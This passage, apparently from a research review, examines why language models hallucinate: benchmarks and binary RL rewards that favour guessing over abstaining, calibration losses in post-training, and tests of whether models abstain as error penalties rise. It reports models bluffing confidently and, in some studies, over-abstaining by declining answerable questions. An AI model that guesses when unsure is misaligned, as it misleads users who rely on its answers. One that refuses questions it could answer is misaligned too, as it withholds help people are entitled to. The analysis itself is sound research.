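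Now suppose developers train the model to answer "I don't know" about the schoolteacher, although the training text always gives a date in such sentences. The model then always gives an answer that never appears there, so δ is 1, its maximum, and the error rate is zero. The bound implies that a model can avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by making δ large, so Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

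For the decision threshold, calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives Einstein's birthday with 99% confidence and declines to give the schoolteacher's can be perfectly calibrated in this sense, even though it no longer imitates its training text. Losing next-word calibration is therefore not a fault in itself.

The theorem doesn't justify every loss of calibration, however. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The model could only answer A, B, C or D, so it couldn't have given up calibration in order to abstain when unsure.

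### Scores that give nothing for abstaining

Let p be the probability that a model's best guess is right. When a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected scores are

guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Under accuracy scoring, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the probability p of being right is above zero, even if it is only 1/365. Accuracy scoring sets the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, to zero, so the threshold for answering is also zero. This suits only a user who loses nothing by being misled.

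Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included tests of academic knowledge and mathematics, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to software passes a set of tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff could still score higher than an honest "I don't know". The survey was small and deliberately covered prominent benchmarks, and some lesser-known tests do reward abstention.

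The effect on rankings can be large. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published with the preprint, gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table converts these results to points per 100 questions, subtracting λ points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
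| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

With no penalty, o4-mini leads GPT-5-thinking-mini by two points, but it trails by 47 points at λ = 1 and by 145 at λ = 3. The ranking reverses at λ = 2/49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 1/25 as much harm as a right answer does good. At λ = 1 and λ = 3, both models score below zero, which is what a program that always answers "I don't know" would score. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, below the 50% needed to break even at λ = 1.

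Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison and found that GPT-5-mini again had the lower accuracy, 16.0% against 20.6%. When they told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy had come from declining to guess. It had also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. Before the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. The extra guesses raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, which means only about 9% of them were right.

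### Binary rewards in RLVR

Right-or-wrong marking affects a model more directly when it is the training reward, as it often is in RLVR. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose a group contains one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. If the right answer earns +1 and the other three responses earn −1, the average is −0.5. The abstention and the wrong answers are equally far below average, so training discourages them equally. If a group has no right answers, all the rewards are the same, so training on that group doesn't favor abstaining. But if abstention earns 0, the average in the first group is −0.25, and training reinforces the abstention because 0 is above average.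 Training would still discourage abstention in a group with more right answers than wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues compared these rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered without consulting documents. The abstention rates are 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
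|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward produced the highest accuracy and the most errors. When the model could consult documents, binary training raised accuracy by 14.5 points, which lowered the error rate from 54.1% to 47.7%, but the model still almost never abstained afterward.

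Other experiments found the same tendency. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of unanswerable maths problems before standard reinforcement training and 8% after it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reversed the incentive by giving the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a right answer. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before, but after this training it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test. Its accuracy on the rest was 40.2%, up from 22.3% on the questions it had attempted before. The model would have scored best under that reward by abstaining whenever it had any doubt, yet it kept answering questions that it mostly got wrong, so the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict how much training will change a model's behaviour.

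Training a model to abstain can also greatly reduce its accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% in one and from 57.9% to 24.5% in another, largely because they declined questions that other models answered correctly. An accuracy leaderboard would rank these models lower, and a user with a low error penalty would have good reason to do the same.

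### RLHF as a remedy

RLHF gets less of the blame in the incentive account than in the account based on human ratings. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is compatible with the evidence that reward models penalise hedging. Most raters recognise a popular conspiracy theory, so RLHF can teach a model not to repeat it while still rewarding confident guesses about eviction deadlines. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names both benchmark scoring and RLHF's preference for confident answers as causes of hallucination.

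*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared training stages on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, such as those with false premises or no known answer. Instruction tuning and DPO mostly increased the share of these questions that Tülu 3 models declined, although abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during instruction tuning. RLVR then reduced the overall share. In this pipeline, training on preferences hurt abstention less than training on checkable answers. A rater can often see that a question has a false premise, but the tenant's question has a definite answer that the rater may not know. These results are therefore weak evidence of how preference training affects abstention on questions like the tenant's.

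### How far benchmarks shape training

A leaderboard score can affect a model only through developers' choices of data, methods and versions to release, whereas a training reward is used to adjust the model's weights. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues assert that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, but they cite no study or measurements. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI and may know this from experience, but outsiders can't check it. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version added experiments in which a method for reducing errors also lowered accuracy, but they don't show that any developer rejected such a method for that reason.

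The SimpleQA comparison counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini after o4-mini, although the newer model had slightly lower accuracy and abstained far more often. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, while most prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Developers evidently have goals besides accuracy scores. Experiments provide fairly strong evidence that binary rewards suppress abstention, but the influence of leaderboards, though plausible, has not been measured.

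Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, must always produce another token and cannot detect when it lacks a fact. Because its probabilities reflect patterns in text, they argue, rewarding abstention would only teach it another verbal pattern. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured set of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. In their earlier experiments, this prevented all false answers.

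A model can abstain by producing the tokens "I don't know", so having to produce tokens doesn't prevent abstention. The model also has to abstain on the right questions, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were far from random. Li and Gu (2026) found in *AbstentionOPSD* that reasoning models often note in their working that a problem lacks a premise, then invent one and answer anyway. Ten training updates on a single unanswerable problem were enough to restore abstention on seven benchmarks.

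Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case on facts that a model has learned wrongly. If its training text repeated an outdated eviction deadline many times, the model may show no sign of uncertainty, and a penalty for errors won't make it abstain unless training includes that question or similar ones. An external check could catch the mistake if someone keeps the list of deadlines up to date.

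## Measured calibration before and after post-training

Raters who dislike hedging and tests that give no credit for abstaining both push models towards overconfidence. To measure how much models shift, researchers have to compare the same model's confidence before and after post-training. Only a few studies do this, and they measure different kinds of confidence.

### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and recorded the probability each version assigned to the options A to D. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted how often those in each group were correct. The base model's probabilities generally matched these frequencies, but the post-trained model's matched them much less closely. OpenAI writes that post-training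 "hurts calibration significantly".

GPT-4 doesn't seem to have lost knowledge during post-training. On the multiple-choice questions in the exams that OpenAI used, the base and post-trained models did equally well on average. Post-training also greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the model's probabilities became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct.

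The plots compare only the start and the end of post-training, so they can't show how much each stage contributed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite them for the claim that both instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration, but the plots can't establish that each one does.

### A loss that one number mostly repaired

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt labeled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

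Calibration also depended on how the models were prompted. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without solved examples in the prompt, these judgments were poorly calibrated, with most probabilities near 50%.

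In another experiment they trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether their answer would be correct. After training on trivia alone, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion test. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85. A model that predicts well which trivia questions it will get right may therefore still predict poorly on questions about eviction law.

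Kadavath and colleagues gave RLHF only a quick experiment. Their RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but most of the problem disappeared when they adjusted its temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. For options with probabilities p_i, a temperature T gives

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

A temperature (T) above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. With two options and T = 2.5, 0.97 becomes 0.80 and 0.60 becomes 0.54. This temperature improved calibration on three different tests, so the model's original probabilities still contained most of the information about which answers were doubtful but were too extreme.

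The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how such an exaggeration could arise. Suppose the reward for an answer rises with the log of its probability under the original model, so that r(y) = c ln π_ref(y). The optimum is then

π(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) / Z

which is the original distribution with every probability raised to the same power. A temperature of 1 + c/β undoes it exactly, and T = 2.5 corresponds to c/β = 1.5. Real rewards are messier. Rewards for assured wording or for agreeing with the user needn't follow the original model's probabilities at all, and no single temperature would undo their effects. Kadavath and colleagues themselves warn that more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

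The repair also requires token probabilities and a set of questions with known answers. The tenant doesn't have these, though a company building a legal service on an open model could.

### Asking the model for its confidence

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) looked for a confidence signal that ordinary users could obtain by asking five RLHF models for a short answer and the probability that it was right. Many of the models' developers withheld token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the models' own probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed in meaning with the most common one.

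The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) first for this sampled agreement and then for stated confidence. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions and SciQ contains science exam questions. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" gap, so these figures are safer to compare with each other than with those from other studies.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
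|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped further in many cases, and cut GPT-4's error on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering didn't help.

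Stated confidence has a smaller advantage over sampled agreement on other measures. After Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to both, sampled agreement had the better Brier score on TriviaQA for four of the five models. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence did better for all five, but its errors were still large.

The models could also express their confidence by choosing from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on SciQ was 0.148 when each phrase was converted to the probability that people in a survey attached to it. The error fell to 0.028 when each phrase was converted to the actual accuracy of answers given with that phrase on other questions. GPT-4's answers were right at a stable rate for each phrase, but those rates differed from what people take the phrases to mean.

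These results compare two signals in the same post-trained models, so they don't show that RLHF leaves stated confidence intact, although they are sometimes read that way. Stated confidence can be the better calibrated of the two and still be worse calibrated than it was before RLHF. Tian and colleagues made one before-and-after comparison, and found that Llama-2-70B's token probabilities were generally less well calibrated in the chat version than in the base version. Like OpenAI's plots, this comparison measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and RLHF.

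### Instruction tuning or RLHF?

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu et al., 2023) measured calibration separately for each stage. It found instead that instruction tuning worsened calibration and that RLHF did not worsen it significantly further, even after three passes through the data.

They tuned LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of examples generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They then applied RLHF to a model tuned on Alpaca. At each stage they measured token probabilities on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

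How much instruction tuning harmed calibration depended heavily on the training data and method. Updating all the model's weights on Alpaca did the most harm, and more passes through the data generally made calibration worse. OpenAssistant did less harm, possibly because its examples are more varied. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, nearly prevented the decline, and further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, one pass with OpenAssistant or with LoRA left the model better calibrated than the base model.

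This is good evidence that instruction tuning alone can damage calibration. The evidence that RLHF is harmless is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage. LoRA had made instruction tuning nearly harmless, so the small effect of RLHF may be due to LoRA. A fair test would update all the weights in both stages or use LoRA in both.

Several other differences could help reconcile this result with the earlier ones.

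| Study | Comparison | Confidence measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 before and after all post-training | Probabilities of the letters A to D | Much worse |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Base models and an RLHF model made from them | Token probabilities | Much worse, but mostly repaired by a temperature |
| Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-70B base and chat versions | Token probabilities | Generally worse |
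| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after each stage | Probabilities of next tokens and letters | Worse after instruction tuning, little change after RLHF |

Kadavath and colleagues describe no separate instruction-tuning stage, so their RLHF started from a well-calibrated base model and had more calibration to lose. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model that instruction tuning had already made overconfident. If RLHF had come first, it might have appeared to cause more of the miscalibration.

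The preference data differ too. Zhu and colleagues used answers ranked by GPT-4 and prompts from Alpaca, which the model had already seen. OpenAI used its own human feedback on a much larger model and may have trained it for much longer. The amplification formula predicts little change when the drift penalty is strong or training stops early, so the results of a light run of RLHF can't show what a heavy run would do.

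Two of the three tasks also measure next-word calibration, which a model can lose just by ceasing to imitate its training text. Only the MMLU probabilities correspond to the p in the decision threshold. None of the tasks involves stated confidence. Leng and colleagues' experiments suggest a similar pattern there, since their instruction-tuned Llama model already stated near-total confidence on maths problems before RLHF.

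Together, the four studies make it fairly clear that post-training as a whole usually harms the calibration of token probabilities, but they don't show that RLHF causes most of the harm. RLHF's share probably varies with the training recipe, and large developers rarely publish their recipes in enough detail for outsiders to determine that share.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

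More recent work mostly measures stated confidence in finished models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan beforehand so that they couldn't choose it to suit the results.

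The models' average stated confidence in their chosen answers was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The gap depends on the mix of questions. Weighting the six question sets equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The next table shows the paper's results on each set, averaged across the eleven models.

| Question set | Average accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ: science questions | 96% | 91% |
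| SAT-EN: reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ: true-or-false questions | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR: logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval: predicting age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval: judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy does as difficulty increases.

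Sorting tests by their scores can produce some of this pattern by chance, because a model that happens to do badly on a test will also look overconfident on it. Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, whose difficulty doesn't depend on the models' scores. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to guess their age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

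A straight line through these two points has a slope of (80.5 − 34.2)/(92.0 − 9.6), or 0.56, so stated confidence rises by fewer than six points when the true probability rises by ten. The two are equal at about 66%, but this crossing point doesn't hold for every dataset. On BoolQ, the models were overconfident at 82% accuracy. Subtracting nine points from every stated probability would remove the average overconfidence but make the figures on science and reading questions even less accurate.

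The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models. Three of them often cited specific figures from the life tables, so memory may explain part of their advantage. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did, and its ECE was 0.040.

Reasoning didn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere. In HaluEval, the model estimates how likely an answer is to be right. The prompt presents the answer as the model's own earlier work, but about half the answers are fabricated. OpenAI's o3 gave an average estimate of 54%, with an ECE of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, with an ECE of 0.45. The framing may have contributed to the overconfidence, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

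On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% but was right 36% of the time, while o3 stated 82% and was right 97% of the time. At an error penalty of λ = 4, which sets the threshold for acting at 0.8, a user who acted on all of GPT-4o's answers would lose 2.20 per question, and one who acted on all of o3's would gain 0.83. Because the two models' average confidence was almost the same, a user who had learned from experience how far to trust one model's figures would badly misjudge the other's. The set is small because Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 puzzles, out of 230, to which every model gave a usable response.

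They also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, consistent with Tian and colleagues' result. But the models reasoned before answering. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it is almost certain to give C as its answer, so the token probability partly measures whether the model will repeat itself.

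The study included no base models, so its results can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence. Noisy estimates of difficulty would produce the hard-easy effect with or without RLHF.

### What a hallucination rate measures

For the newest models, one of the most prominent related figures is a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes it for AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. If R is the share of questions it gets right and W the share it gets wrong, then

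hallucination rate = W / (1 − R)

In fall 2026, this rate among leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on these questions.

A model with a hallucination rate of 59% can therefore still be right in most of the answers it gives. For example, a model that gets 90% of questions right, gets 5.9% wrong and declines the rest has a hallucination rate of 59%, but 94% of its answers are right. A second model that gets 20% right, gets 3.2% wrong and declines the rest has a rate of 4%, but only 86% of its answers are right. Someone who has already received an answer has more reason to trust it if it came from the first model, but the second is much less likely to mislead on a question that neither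 can answer correctly.

The rate doesn't measure calibration either, because it doesn't use the model's confidence. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model's confidence in it was 55% or 100%. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. On the same leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting had an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43 on the Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must have been wrong on about 24% of questions, which leaves at most 9% for abstentions and implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. If the model then learned the answers to that 9% and its other answers stayed the same, its hallucination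 rate would rise to 100%.

The Omniscience Index is closer to the decision rule because it equals the expected payoff when the penalty λ is 1. That penalty is too low for the tenant, but most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined do not penalize bluffing at all.

These results also feed into a prominent overall ranking. In the version of its Intelligence Index announced in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the second part is simply one minus the hallucination rate H, guessing raises a model's expected score only when

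p > 1 / (3 − 2R − H)

For a model with R and H both at 50%, that means a probability above two in three, so developers who want a high ranking have some reason to train models to abstain. GPT-6.2 Astra still came second overall because other tests make up the remaining 85% of the index. The October update also replaced some AA-Omniscience questions, so a change in a model's rate between versions may come from the new questions.

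### The missing measurements

Developers could settle much of this themselves by measuring calibration. This requires a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most current benchmarks already supply both. Calibration is harder to measure for long, open-ended answers, because they may be partly right and have no single probability to read off.

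A September 2026 review found no calibration figures in nine model releases, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reviewers describe it as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review doesn't cover models released that autumn, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

They name the GPT-4 report as a notable earlier exception. Outsiders can ask a closed model how confident it is and check its answers, as Michael and colleagues did. But they can't repeat the comparison OpenAI published in 2023 without access to the base model, so only a closed model's developer can find out how much post-training has reduced its calibration.

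## Whether models change their behaviour when errors are costly

A calibrated probability is useful only if someone compares it with the decision threshold, λ/(1+λ), and acts on the result. A company that runs a legal service can write that comparison into its software. In an ordinary chat, the model in effect makes the decision itself when it either gives the tenant a deadline or tells him to ring the clerk. It can make the wrong decision because it misjudges how likely "ten days" is to be right, or because it judges the chance correctly but answers even though that chance is below the threshold. Calibration studies measure only the first kind of error. To test for the second, researchers keep the questions the same, raise the stated penalty for a wrong answer, and check whether the model answers fewer questions.

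### Penalties of up to 100

Wang and colleagues built a test of this kind, called RiskEval, and ran it on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose expert questions these models mostly get wrong. The researchers told each model the payoffs that set the decision threshold, including the penalty λ for a wrong answer, and asked for its confidence as a number. At the highest penalty, λ = 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

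Models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. They divided every score by 1 + λ so that they could average across penalties. On this scale, a model that answers a share f of the questions, and gets a share a of those right, scores

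f × (a − λ/(1+λ))

A model that always abstains scores 0, and one that answers every question incorrectly scores close to −1 at high penalties. The table gives the results for two of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score by its own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
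| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-mini would have avoided 84% of its loss by answering only when its stated confidence was above the threshold. The remaining 16% came from inaccurate confidence. This policy can't lose on average if the probabilities are accurate, so a score of −0.087 means that GPT-5-mini's answers above the threshold were right too rarely to justify the risk. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's loss divides almost evenly between the two causes, because so many of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above the threshold.

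The other eight models' scores also stayed below zero after the correction, so users would have done better at these penalties by not consulting any of the ten. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) on HLE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. GPT-5-nano's score came closest to zero, at −0.004, mainly because its average confidence was only 51% and the threshold would have withheld almost all its answers.

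Wang and colleagues write that models "almost never abstain" under high penalties, which is too strong for GPT-5-mini. Its confidence and calibration error suggest that it was right on roughly one HLE question in ten, and at that accuracy it would have scored below −0.8 if it had answered everything. It scored −0.537, so it must have declined a fair share of the questions, but it didn't decline many more when the penalty rose.

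On GPQA, where GPT-5-mini had a low calibration error of 0.089, the threshold raised its score at high penalties from −0.181 to 0.007, slightly better than abstaining on every question. On GSM8K, the models were right so often that the threshold made little difference. It hurt GPT-5-nano, which was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 81%, so the program discarded correct answers. Software that applies a threshold therefore helps most when a model's stated confidence is fairly accurate but the model doesn't use it to decide whether to answer.

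Wang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by prompting the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. Abstention rates hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the tendency to answer is deep and that simple prompting can't override it.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Both versions listed the score for abstaining and then instructed the model to provide its "best answer". Only the second explained when to abstain, and neither gave the confidence threshold for answering. A model might reasonably treat 67% confidence as enough unless it calculates that a penalty of 20 requires 95%.

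### Stating the rule in the question

In experiments for their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues found that models did respond to the stakes. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA and added the scoring rule to each question, a format they call an open rubric. The rule gave partial credit for abstaining, such as 75% of the credit for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining t and a wrong answer 0, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ = t/(1 − t). Abstention credits of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% therefore correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

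Every model abstained more each time the credit increased, with one exception. The next table shows average scores at λ = 1. The last column gives scores when the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
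| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised all four scores. The consistency check raised them further, including at the other penalties. The check gives the model evidence about its own reliability that it either lacks or doesn't use when it answers only once.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check. Under the rules they were given, a model should answer only when at least 75% sure at a penalty of 3, and at least 90% sure at 9. A score below zero means that the answers a model chose to give were right less often than that, so the models changed their behaviour in the right direction but not by enough.

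In both studies, models lost points at high penalties, but the results differ on whether abstention rises with the stakes. The choice of models might explain this difference, since Kalai and colleagues used the developers' flagships while RiskEval used mostly smaller or cheaper models. But GPT-5-mini was tested in both, and it can clearly change how often it abstains, since on SimpleQA it almost stopped abstaining when the prompt told it to guess because errors carried no penalty.

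The wording is a more likely cause. "Make your best guess" is an explicit instruction, whereas a model has to infer what to do from RiskEval's payoffs. Offering credit for abstaining probably mattered less, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small trial that stated penalties instead. The questions may also have contributed. SimpleQA questions cover isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't, while HLE problems often require a chain of reasoning that can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. Running the same models on both sets of questions with both prompts would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this.

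Kalai and colleagues point out that people seldom state a threshold in real use. The tenant would not tell an assistant that λ is 1,000. The assistant would have to infer from the word "eviction" that a mistake would be very harmful, and an open rubric doesn't test whether it can.

### Calculating expected value

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) examines where the decision whether to answer goes wrong. Its main experiments tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with four options, under varied scoring rules. When a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, answering had a better expected score than declining if the chance of being right was above 1/9, so even a random guess, at 25%, was worthwhile. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, a model needed to be about 89% sure. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong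 one lost a point, so a model could not gain by answering.

The researchers also gave the models a guessing game with the same payoffs, in which one of four identical boxes holds a prize. A guess has exactly a 25% chance of being right, so the model doesn't have to estimate its odds. The table shows how often three of the models declined to guess.

| Points for right / wrong | GPQA: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Boxes: same models |
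|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 7%, 42%, 6% | 99%, 93%, 98% |
| 1 / −8 | 6%, 22%, 5% | 100%, 97%, 99% |
| 8 / −1 | 3%, 6%, 3% | 1%, 0%, 5% |

With the boxes, the models behaved almost perfectly. On the science questions, however, GPT-4o and Gemini answered more than 90% of the time even when answering could not improve their scores. They also made the much smaller mistake of declining a few questions in the low-risk setting, where they should have answered everything. Claude adjusted more than the others but still answered 58% of the questions when answering could only hurt its score.

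The models' written reasoning suggests why. They calculated the expected value of answering in only four of 100 sampled responses to science questions, all four times correctly, compared with 95 of 100 responses in the box game. In the other science responses, they judged the risks intuitively, which could also make them too cautious. In one, a model reasoned that at 95% confidence the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain of 1, although answering was worth +0.55 points on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 8).

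So these models could apply the rule but rarely did so while solving a science problem. The researchers tested this by splitting the task into three separate calls to the model: one to answer the question, one to state a confidence in the answer, and one to decide whether to submit it. At payoffs of 1 and −8, this raised the six models' average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31, where a perfect score is 1. Putting the same three steps into a single prompt barely changed the score (−3.43). Using separate calls also improved two early reasoning models, from −1.74 to −0.52 for o3-mini and from −1.41 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-R1.

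These scores are still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question, again partly because its confidence estimates are poor. Showing the model the reasoning behind its chosen letter, instead of the letter alone, made its confidence less well calibrated and usually lowered the final score. One would expect this if a model's own arguments raise its confidence even when its answer is wrong.

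The separate steps also take more computing time, and they can lower scores when the penalty for errors is small. With payoffs of 8 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average GPQA score fell from 0.41 with an ordinary prompt to 0.36, because the models declined questions that were worth a guess.

### Handing a case to a person

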